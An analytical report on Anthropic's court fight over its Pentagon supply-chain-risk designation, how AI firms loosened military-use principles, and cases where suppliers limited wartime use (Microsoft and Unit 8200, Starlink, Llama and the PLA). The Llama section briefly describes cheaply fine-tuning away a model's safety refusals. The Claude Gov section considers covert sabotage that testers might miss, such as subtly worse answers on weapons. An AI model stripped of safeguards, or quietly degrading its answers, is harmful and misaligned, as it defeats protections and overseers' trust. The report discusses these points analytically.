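The Pentagon also broke its own rules, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while still negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government said a reorganisation had made his office responsible for AI risks, but it had not changed the regulation. An assessment by an independent official might have mattered more than any other safeguard, because a negotiator is badly placed to judge whether the other side is stubborn or dangerous.

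Lin considered these errors serious enough to set the designation aside completely. In the Hesai case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures did not help Anthropic in Washington, where the majority upheld an exclusion that needed the same written finding.

### No ruling on how the military used Claude

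None of these rulings limited a military operation. No judge decided whether the Pentagon had broken Anthropic's terms in Venezuela or Iran, or whether Claude is fit to choose targets. Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, the Pentagon could still have refused to buy a model that came with those terms.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority to issue the ban. She also ruled for NASA, the Commerce Department and three other agencies on one claim, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions to drop Claude.

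The litigation narrowed the Section 3252 designation in practice, partly because of what government lawyers had to say to defend it. According to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the San Francisco court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. This was much narrower than Hegseth's original order to contractors. The lawyers' statements probably mattered more than the constitutional argument to a firm deciding whether to cancel its Claude subscription.

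### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. This argument is close to Henderson's and is probably Anthropic's best chance, because the full court could accept it without second-guessing the Pentagon about any operation.

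Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Morse expects the court to rehear Anthropic's case too. It had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The petition matters to other suppliers because only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under Section 4713. The panel's definition will therefore apply across the country unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. The Ninth Circuit could still take a different view of Section 3252 or of the free speech claim. But even if it agreed with Judge Lin on everything, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under Section 4713.

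## Do published principles bind those who publish them?

A company can rewrite its published principles at any time, so it seldom has to break them. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. By the time American forces used frontier AI against Iran, those rules placed few limits on military customers.

### How four companies changed their rules

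Google wrote its principles in 2018 because of a staff revolt over Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards", according to Digital Trends. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reprints the list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google added that the list "may evolve". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how the company would be held accountable for keeping to the list.

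Even this pledge might not have kept Google's Gemini models out of a targeting system. Google could have argued that injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model, though critics would have replied that the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation".

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. It added that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. The post does not mention weapons. Google still promised, as it had in 2018, to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law, but it dropped the two items that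 named particular uses.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that under the new version users could not harm others or "develop or use weapons", but that the policy no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI first said it wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" document, then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety.

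OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They still prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI can approve exceptions for national security customers. The conditions for these exceptions come from principles that OpenAI published in July, after consulting staff and David Kris, a former Justice Department official. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the principles also apply to its existing Pentagon work and are consistent with the limits it announced in February.

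It is doubtful that OpenAI's published principles on weapons bind it. In February, one of its "red lines" was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." In July, it ruled out systems that choose and attack targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and operating limits set by people. It added that appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". A commander could therefore set the type of target, the area and the duration, then let a weapon choose what to hit. The February red line, read plainly, forbids this. The July principles are closer to the contract, which had never been as strict as the red line.

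The principles are also stricter about human judgement, which OpenAI says must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It says reviewers may lack the time to assess a system's output. This addresses the worry about hurried target reviews in Iran, which a bare requirement for human approval does not. But OpenAI decides how to apply the principles, and it plans to build "case law" that it will share within the company. Outsiders may never learn which requests it refused.

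Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and its acceptable use policy prohibited using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, days after reports that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, Meta kept the general ban but made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that this would strengthen American security and help American open models become the world's standard ahead of Chinese ones.

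Anthropic made its first exceptions for governments in mid-2024. It let "carefully selected" agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity, but kept its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. Its public help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, still described roughly this arrangement in December 2025. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon went further and allowed offensive cyber operations. By February 2026, Amodei was calling partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", while refusing to give up the two remaining restrictions (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

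Anthropic said it made these exceptions because a government's mission and legal powers differ from those of an ordinary customer. It said it would consider how much independent oversight an agency has and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company. Those criteria are sensible, but the Pentagon might not have met the second in early 2026.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each have a public ban and a way around it for governments. Their public policies are therefore a poor guide to what an army may do with a model, though they are a fair guide for users such as students and banks.

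### The governments' own principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for what they deploy. "Governable" means staff can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

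Officials sometimes treated the principles as a standard that products could fail. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that most language models on offer "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", The Intercept reported. The Pentagon bought language models within two years, but they had improved a great deal by then, so the purchases do not prove that it ignored the principles.

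The 2020 principles apparently remain in place, despite Hegseth's redefinition of "responsible AI" in January 2026. Their strongest remaining support is probably Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with them. This requirement binds Pentagon staff to the principles, just as a contract can bind a customer to a usage policy. If the rewrite Trump ordered drops the requirement, the principles could stay on the Pentagon's website but have very little effect.

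The international counterpart is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to use military AI consistently with international law, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, to test systems for defined uses, and to be able to switch them off. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the final version in November 2023.

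The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it. An ally that has endorsed it could still cite it when asking how an American targeting system was tested, and could withhold data or access to a base if the answer was unsatisfactory. American support for such texts has also weakened. In February 2026, the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

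### When a public promise has legal force

The most direct way to give a principle legal force is to put it in a contract. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, allow customers to use its services only in compliance with its usage policy. Violating the policy is then a breach of contract, though the supplier's remedy is still usually money, which usually comes late.

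A principle can also lose much of its content when a company writes it into a contract. OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons became a clause that applies only where law or policy already requires human control. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts said that the reported wording of Google's limits does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance.

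Even without a contract, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's public promise as deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The commission has mostly used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. Private plaintiffs have had some success too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over allegedly false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year.

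Specific claims carry the most risk for a company. A statement that it values human judgement is too vague to be false, but OpenAI told the public it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons under their agreement. If that claim proved wrong and OpenAI had known of the problem, a regulator would have some basis for a case. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, which suggests that such claims affect what people buy.

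But a deception case would be against the company, and the commission has no power to stop the Pentagon from using a model. It could order OpenAI to correct its claims and perhaps compensate customers, but the company's easiest way to comply might be to delete the promise. The commission would also need evidence about classified operations, and the president, who commands the military, appoints its members. A company can largely avoid a deception case by announcing a change in advance, as Google did.

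Investors have a weaker claim. They can sue if a false statement about something important misled them when they bought shares, but courts tend to treat ethical commitments as aspirations. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive violated the ethics code he had publicly promoted, a federal appeals court rejected the shareholders' lawsuit in 2017, largely for that reason. A precise claim about how a product works would be easier to sue over.

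Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are also public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, and judges defer to informed directors who have no conflict of interest. The duty probably helps more as a defence for directors. If investors sued Anthropic's directors for giving up a Pentagon contract, the directors could answer that the law lets them put some things ahead of profit. Neither kind of lawsuit would let a judge control how an army uses a model it already has.

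### Pressure from staff

Employees have sometimes achieved more than these legal routes. More than 4,000 Google workers signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, and *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its principles. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and used the resulting system in Iran.

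Google's staff tried again in February 2026, when more than 100 of them asked for limits on Gemini similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). On 27 April more than 600 urged Pichai to refuse classified military work, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google signed the classified agreement the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

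A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for workers to organise. A current researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal. In 2026 Google could point out that its main rivals had accepted similar terms, and that the one company to refuse had been blacklisted.

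Parts of the review process Google built around its 2018 principles may still have been working. Google carried out more than 500 reviews under the principles in 2023, and it left the Pentagon's drone swarm competition in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. Oddly, it then sold the Pentagon classified access to Gemini. One possible explanation is that Google, according to its 2025 announcement, considers whether a project needs custom research or uses widely available technology. By this standard, a reviewer can turn down a custom drone project fairly easily but would find it much harder to refuse access to a general-purpose model, even if soldiers use it for targeting.

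OpenAI conceded more. Its February agreement led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days OpenAI obtained the contract language on purchased data. This is the best evidence that public pressure can tighten a military contract. The pressure worked on a company with a very large consumer business, when the Pentagon had just lost one AI supplier and presumably did not want to lose another. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so the people who had pressed for changes could not check what they had obtained.

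OpenAI has since hired people to work on these limits. Its human rights lead, Sarah Yager, at first suspected her job was a publicity stunt, but told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, that she had seen some early success in influencing safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, who has Pentagon experience, is now responsible for the company's military limits. She may know better than most which promises an officer could evade, though critics will worry that she sympathises with the Pentagon as a customer.

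Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. They filed a brief in their personal capacities on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A group of investors, including the Omidyar Network, also backed Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit accepted the briefs and ruled for the Pentagon six months later. The employees' support may have mattered more inside their own companies than in court, since managers could see that some staff wanted the limits Anthropic had kept.

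### Did refusing pay?

When the appeals court declined in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it said some evidence "suggests that Anthropic has financially benefited from its refusal". Its order quoted a trade publication's suggestion that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years".

The judges did not calculate whether the company had gained more than it lost. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, and in early April it was too soon to know how many business customers would leave.

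If the judges were right, though, a company can afford to keep some principles because its customers like them. Customer approval is more likely to help a company that sells to the public than a defence contractor whose main customer is the Pentagon. The benefit also depends on publicity, and a second or third company to refuse the same clause would probably get less of it but could face the same blacklisting.

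### Are principles worthless?

Google's record supports the cynical view. It made an unqualified promise under pressure, left it published for almost seven years, and removed it before signing the Pentagon agreements that would have tested it.

Anthropic's refusal suggests that at least some such promises affect what companies do. The company gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million after the Pentagon had threatened to designate it a supply chain risk. It could have avoided the ban by signing. Even if the publicity later helped, Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused.

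The refusal proves less than Anthropic's admirers sometimes suggest. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon, so its principles were quite flexible. The two restrictions it kept were also contract terms, and its leaders seem to have believed in them before publicising them. Publication probably helped by making retreat more embarrassing. After Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, he could hardly have signed the next afternoon. But the refusal bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon could buy from companies that had made no such promise.

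The restriction on weapons is also less durable than the one on mass surveillance. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so if tests went well and safeguards improved, Anthropic could drop that restriction and truthfully say that its principles had not changed. It would be much harder for Anthropic to justify dropping the restriction on mass surveillance this way, which Amodei called "incompatible with democratic values", because a more capable model would make that problem worse.

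## When has a company stopped or limited a government's wartime use?

The few companies known to have cut off an army, or refused part of what it wanted, all ran the service the army was using, which gave them a way to act on their principles. Running the service was not always enough, because a company also has to find out what the army is doing, and an army with another supplier can use that one instead.

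### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and its officers could play them back and analyse them. Sources in the unit told the Guardian that the recordings had helped officers prepare airstrikes.

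Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli military business once. In May 2025 it said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and had no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the government cloud that other companies supplied to the ministry, but Unit 8200's recordings were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

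Microsoft missed them partly because it had promised customers not to look at their files. Its president, Brad Smith, said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Staff may also have kept quiet. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not told headquarters everything they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

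After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. CBS News noted that Microsoft did not explain what the evidence showed. Billing records can show that a spy agency is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls, so Microsoft depended on the journalists for that information.

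Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service, which it said prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its May summary of the terms had mentioned harm to people and effects prohibited by law, but not surveillance, so the ministry might have had grounds to dispute the wording. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft could stop the service without first going to court and leave the ministry to contest the decision, whereas a supplier that suspected a breach in the American cases would have had to go to court while the army kept using the software.

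Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft's announcement. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints the Guardian's story, says that the unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before the announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this.

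Microsoft therefore seems to have made the surveillance harder without ending it. The unit had to move its data in a hurry and lost some AI tools. Publicity may have had more effect than the cut-off, since the move began before Microsoft announced the second review.

Microsoft may have had more effect when the customer had to ask first. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, and says it approved some requests and denied others. A denial may have prevented a use, which is the hardest effect to find in any of these cases. Microsoft has not said what it denied, or whether Israel got the same help from somebody else.

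Microsoft lost business over the dispute. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units were estimated to have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications such as office software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers left, and the company temporarily put the office under its French management.

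Israeli analysts saw the cut-off as a warning. The Israel Democracy Institute called it "the push of a button in Redmond", where Microsoft has its headquarters, and treated it as a weakness in Israel's national security. Lawfare saw the power to cut off service as a new check on state surveillance, though one that brings responsibilities for the companies that have it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the weakness alarmed people because it let a company check what a state could do.

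In June 2026 Microsoft said it would improve the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and review sensitive projects again when circumstances change. Employees can now report concerns anonymously. The company is also reconsidering how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. This may be the hardest change, because an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

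### What Google and Amazon reportedly promised

Unit 8200 reportedly chose Amazon, which along with Google had won Israel's Project Nimbus cloud contract in 2021. Microsoft had bid for the contract and lost. It runs for an initial seven years and covers government agencies, security services and military units.

The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an account from +972 Magazine, describes two unusual contract terms. The companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, and they must secretly notify Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. The officials who drafted the contract reportedly feared that employees or shareholders might press a company to cut Israel off. Globes reports that people in the industry believe the two companies accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally.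 The companies also agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators.

The full contract is not public. Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This appears to conflict with the reported ban on restrictions, but both could be true if the ministries accept the policy and the main contract overrides it. Google and Amazon have denied evading their legal obligations.

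If the reports are right, Google and Amazon have much the same technical power as Microsoft but have given up the right to use it. They could disable an account that broke their rules, but doing so would breach their contract, and Israel could demand compensation. A determined company might decide to pay, but one with data centres and staff in Israel would also have to consider what else the government might do. Under American law the roles are reversed, and the government can break a supplier's limit and pay for it afterwards.

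The Nimbus terms reportedly go further than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause because they directly cover the supplier's ability to interrupt the service, which the Pentagon's clause leaves unclear. A customer that can choose among suppliers can also weaken a limit before any war begins. Israel chose its suppliers by competitive tender, so it could make these terms a condition of winning.

### Starlink in Ukraine

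Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is not an AI model, but no other company has had such direct control over a service that an army was using in battle. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian soldiers soon depended on it to communicate and fly drones, and nothing else offered comparable coverage from such small and cheap equipment.

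SpaceX can limit this use without reading anybody's messages. The network needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it, so SpaceX can refuse service in a particular area. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted coverage extended to occupied Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with explosive sea drones. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, then corrected this to say that it had never been on.

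Musk's refusal is probably the clearest known case of a company preventing a particular attack. Ukraine wanted to use the service, had the drones at sea, and could not go ahead as planned. But it attacked the same port with sea drones the following month, so in the longer term the refusal looks more like a delay.

A second episode is more serious but disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink coverage over parts of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Soldiers lost contact with one another, and a Ukrainian official said a planned encirclement failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

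The objections to this arrangement hold even if Musk's judgement was good. He feared that an attack on Crimea might start a nuclear war, which was not a foolish fear, and he had spoken to the Russian ambassador about it. But Ukraine had no say in his decision and nobody to appeal to, and he had not published a rule that its commanders could plan around. Because he controlled one company, he was deciding, attack by attack, how far another country could go in defending itself.

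In Musk's defence, SpaceX was supplying much of the service cheaply or free at the time, and a company that helps a country in one place does not obviously owe it help everywhere. He also said that American sanctions had kept Starlink switched off in Crimea. These arguments are reasonable when the service is a gift, but much weaker once an army relies on it for communications.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a "veto" over operations, but that description fits Musk in 2022 far better. Anthropic had written two restrictions into its contract beforehand and could not enforce either remotely. Yet the Pentagon responded to the Starlink episodes by doing more business with SpaceX. In 2023 it took over a contract for service in Ukraine, and it has since bought Starshield, a government version of Starlink that gives the customer more control. It had few other suppliers to choose from. In May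 2026 it also included SpaceX in its agreements on AI for classified networks.

Starlink also shows that the ability to cut off users is of limited use to a company that cannot identify them. Ukraine said in early 2024 that Russian troops were using Starlink terminals bought through other countries. SpaceX did not sell to Russia, but it could not easily distinguish a Russian terminal near the front from a Ukrainian one a few kilometres away, and cutting off the whole area would have hurt the Ukrainians too. By February 2026 SpaceX had been able to block terminals for four years, but it needed the Ukrainian government's help to identify the Russian ones. That month Ukraine gave SpaceX a register of Ukrainian terminals, and SpaceX blocked the unregistered ones. Russian units lost their connections within days.

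### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta could rely only on the licence for its Llama models, which has never allowed the Chinese military to use them. It had no way to switch the models off and no register of who used them.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, some from institutes under the army's leading research academy, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and answer questions useful for operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to develop airborne jamming strategies.

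Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, and it played down the importance of a single outdated model. It may have been right about the model's importance, since a hundred thousand records is very little training data and no public evidence shows that Chinese forces ever used ChatBIT in an operation. But the licence did not stop the research, and Meta appears to have learned about it only when the researchers published it.

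A company cannot effectively enforce its terms on a model whose weights can be downloaded. A military can copy the files from a third party that doesn't check its identity, which leaves Meta with no account to close. It can also remove the refusals that Meta trained into the model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing this for less than $200 by training the model on examples of compliance. Meta can declare the Chinese army's licence terminated and demand that it delete its copy, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce this.

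Meta can at most keep its next model private, which would deny the improvements to everyone else who uses Llama. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish capable models.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Anthropic was hardly better able to stop or limit the government's use of Claude Gov, although it kept the model's weights secret. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained why in its August findings.

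A deployed Claude model does not change as people use it, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, or patch it as Microsoft might patch Windows. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts afterwards. Its usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not close an account, as Microsoft could, and it had no billing records like Microsoft's to suggest what the customer was doing.

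Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority of the appeals court in Washington answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to rank targets unless a named officer was reviewing them, the Pentagon could keep the old model, but that model would fall further behind every month. Anthropic could not use this dependence on newer models to interrupt an operation, but it could influence what the Pentagon's tools would do a year later.

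The argument is weaker when applied to sabotage. The Pentagon's testers would probably find an open refusal before anyone installed the model, but they might miss something subtler, such as slightly worse answers about certain weapons. Two of the appeals judges expressed this kind of worry at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable". But every developer trains its new versions, and nobody can fully inspect the result. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If influence through training were a reason to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude all of them or build its own models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had said openly which uses it would not accept.

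### More control, more reason to exclude

A supplier's limit protects people best when the supplier can enforce it immediately, but armies also have the most reason to fear that kind of limit. Ukrainian soldiers who lose their connection during an advance are in danger whatever the company's motives. An army that has seen this happen will look for a supplier that cannot cut off service, or one that has promised not to.

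| Case | Could the company stop the use? | What could it see? | Did the user have alternatives? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Yes | Storage and services used, not their contents | Yes | Microsoft disabled some services, apparently after the data had moved |
| Google, Amazon and Israel | Technically, but the contract reportedly forbids it | Not publicly known | Yes, each other | No known restriction |
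| SpaceX and Ukraine | Yes, area by area | Where terminals were | Very few | A planned attack failed in 2022, and perhaps an encirclement |
| SpaceX and Russia | Yes, once Ukraine had identified its own terminals | Where terminals were, but not whose | Few | SpaceX cut off Russian units in 2026 |
| Meta and Chinese researchers | No | Only what they published | Yes | No effect |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | No, except by withholding new versions | Almost nothing | Few at first, several by autumn 2026 | No known use stopped |

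The cases fit this dilemma only loosely. If armies simply excluded the suppliers with the most control, the Pentagon would have dropped SpaceX and kept Anthropic. It would also have been wary of OpenAI, which runs its model from its own cloud and says it controls the filters. The Pentagon treated these companies differently partly because it had no substitute for Starlink, while by February several companies were willing to replace Claude. What officials expect each supplier to do may explain the rest. OpenAI has more power to stop the Pentagon than Anthropic had, but it hasn't publicly used that power against a military operation, and the dilemma won't become a practical problem for it until it does.

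An army can also protect itself without excluding a supplier. It can buy control, as the Pentagon did with Starshield, or get the supplier to promise not to use its control, as Israel reportedly did. Wei and Shu recommend building the system so that losing a supplier does not matter much. The armed forces would own the software that sends requests to models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires a person's approval. Suppliers' models would only produce analysis, and officers could freeze a version they trusted or swap it for a competitor's model. They would judge the system by whether a mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy or withdraws.

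This design would be good for commanders and mixed for everyone else. An army that can replace a model in an afternoon has less reason to punish a supplier for setting conditions, so it might tolerate more of them. But those conditions would also matter less, because the army could send a request that one supplier forbids to another supplier's model. Wei and Shu would move restrictions on use into the layer that the state owns, which works only if the state wants the restrictions.

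### Keeping a limit without a kill switch

A supplier can enforce a narrow limit without some of the powers that make its control alarming. It needs to know whether the army is breaking the limit and to have some way to respond, but it does not need to read every prompt or be able to switch off a headquarters during a battle.

An independent auditor with security clearance and access to the army's logs could supply the knowledge. The auditor could check whether officers were really reviewing each target, and tell the supplier only yes or no. The parties would have to agree on this before the contract starts, as the Microsoft case shows. Covington was independent enough, but Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the law firm from seeing the files that would have settled the question. The logs Wei and Shu want the state to keep would work well for an audit, provided that the people under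 investigation could not edit them.

An auditor can only report, and secrecy might prevent even a one-word answer from reaching the supplier in time. Much would also depend on who could dismiss the auditor. A defence secretary with that power may well use it after an unwelcome answer during a war. The supplier shouldn't have it either, since it could then choose a replacement who shared its views about war. An appointment that neither side can end alone would be safer, though the Pentagon has shown little sign of wanting one.

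An agreed notice period addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown. A supplier could promise to keep the service running for, say, 180 days after announcing that it wanted to leave, the period Hegseth allowed for replacing Claude. It might also have to promise new versions during that time, to answer the appeals court's point about a model that isn't updated. An army with this promise could not plausibly say that the supplier might abandon it in the middle of an operation.

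But 180 days is longer than many wars, and the forbidden use could continue throughout the notice period. Notice can also defeat the purpose of a limit on surveillance, because it gives the customer time to move its data. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data within a few days. A better contract might require long notice for withdrawing the whole service but let the supplier suspend a forbidden use much sooner. Microsoft did something like this when it disabled specified subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Suspending a single use is harder with a general-purpose model than with cloud services, because the same account may be used both to summarise supply reports and to rank targets.

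Auditors and notice would do little if the army could change suppliers, so some people want the main developers to insist on the same limits. Google's employees in effect asked for this when they urged their company to adopt Anthropic's restrictions. If every supplier of a good enough model refused to allow autonomous killing, the Pentagon would have to accept that condition, use a worse model or build its own.

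In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days that they would stop or pause sales of facial recognition to American police. Police forces kept buying it from smaller companies such as Clearview AI. This is a discouraging precedent for a similar refusal by AI developers. The Pentagon could offer a large contract to the first developer that agreed to supply it, and no company can withdraw model weights that have already been published.

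Competitors who agree with each other to refuse a customer's terms may also break antitrust law. They could more safely adopt the same limits independently, or ask the government to put them in every company's contract, as OpenAI says it did with its own terms. The more successful a joint refusal was, the stronger Thayer's objection to a private veto would be. An army can buy from another supplier if one company refuses, but if all of them refuse together, a few executives will have made a rule for the country's defence that no voter approved.
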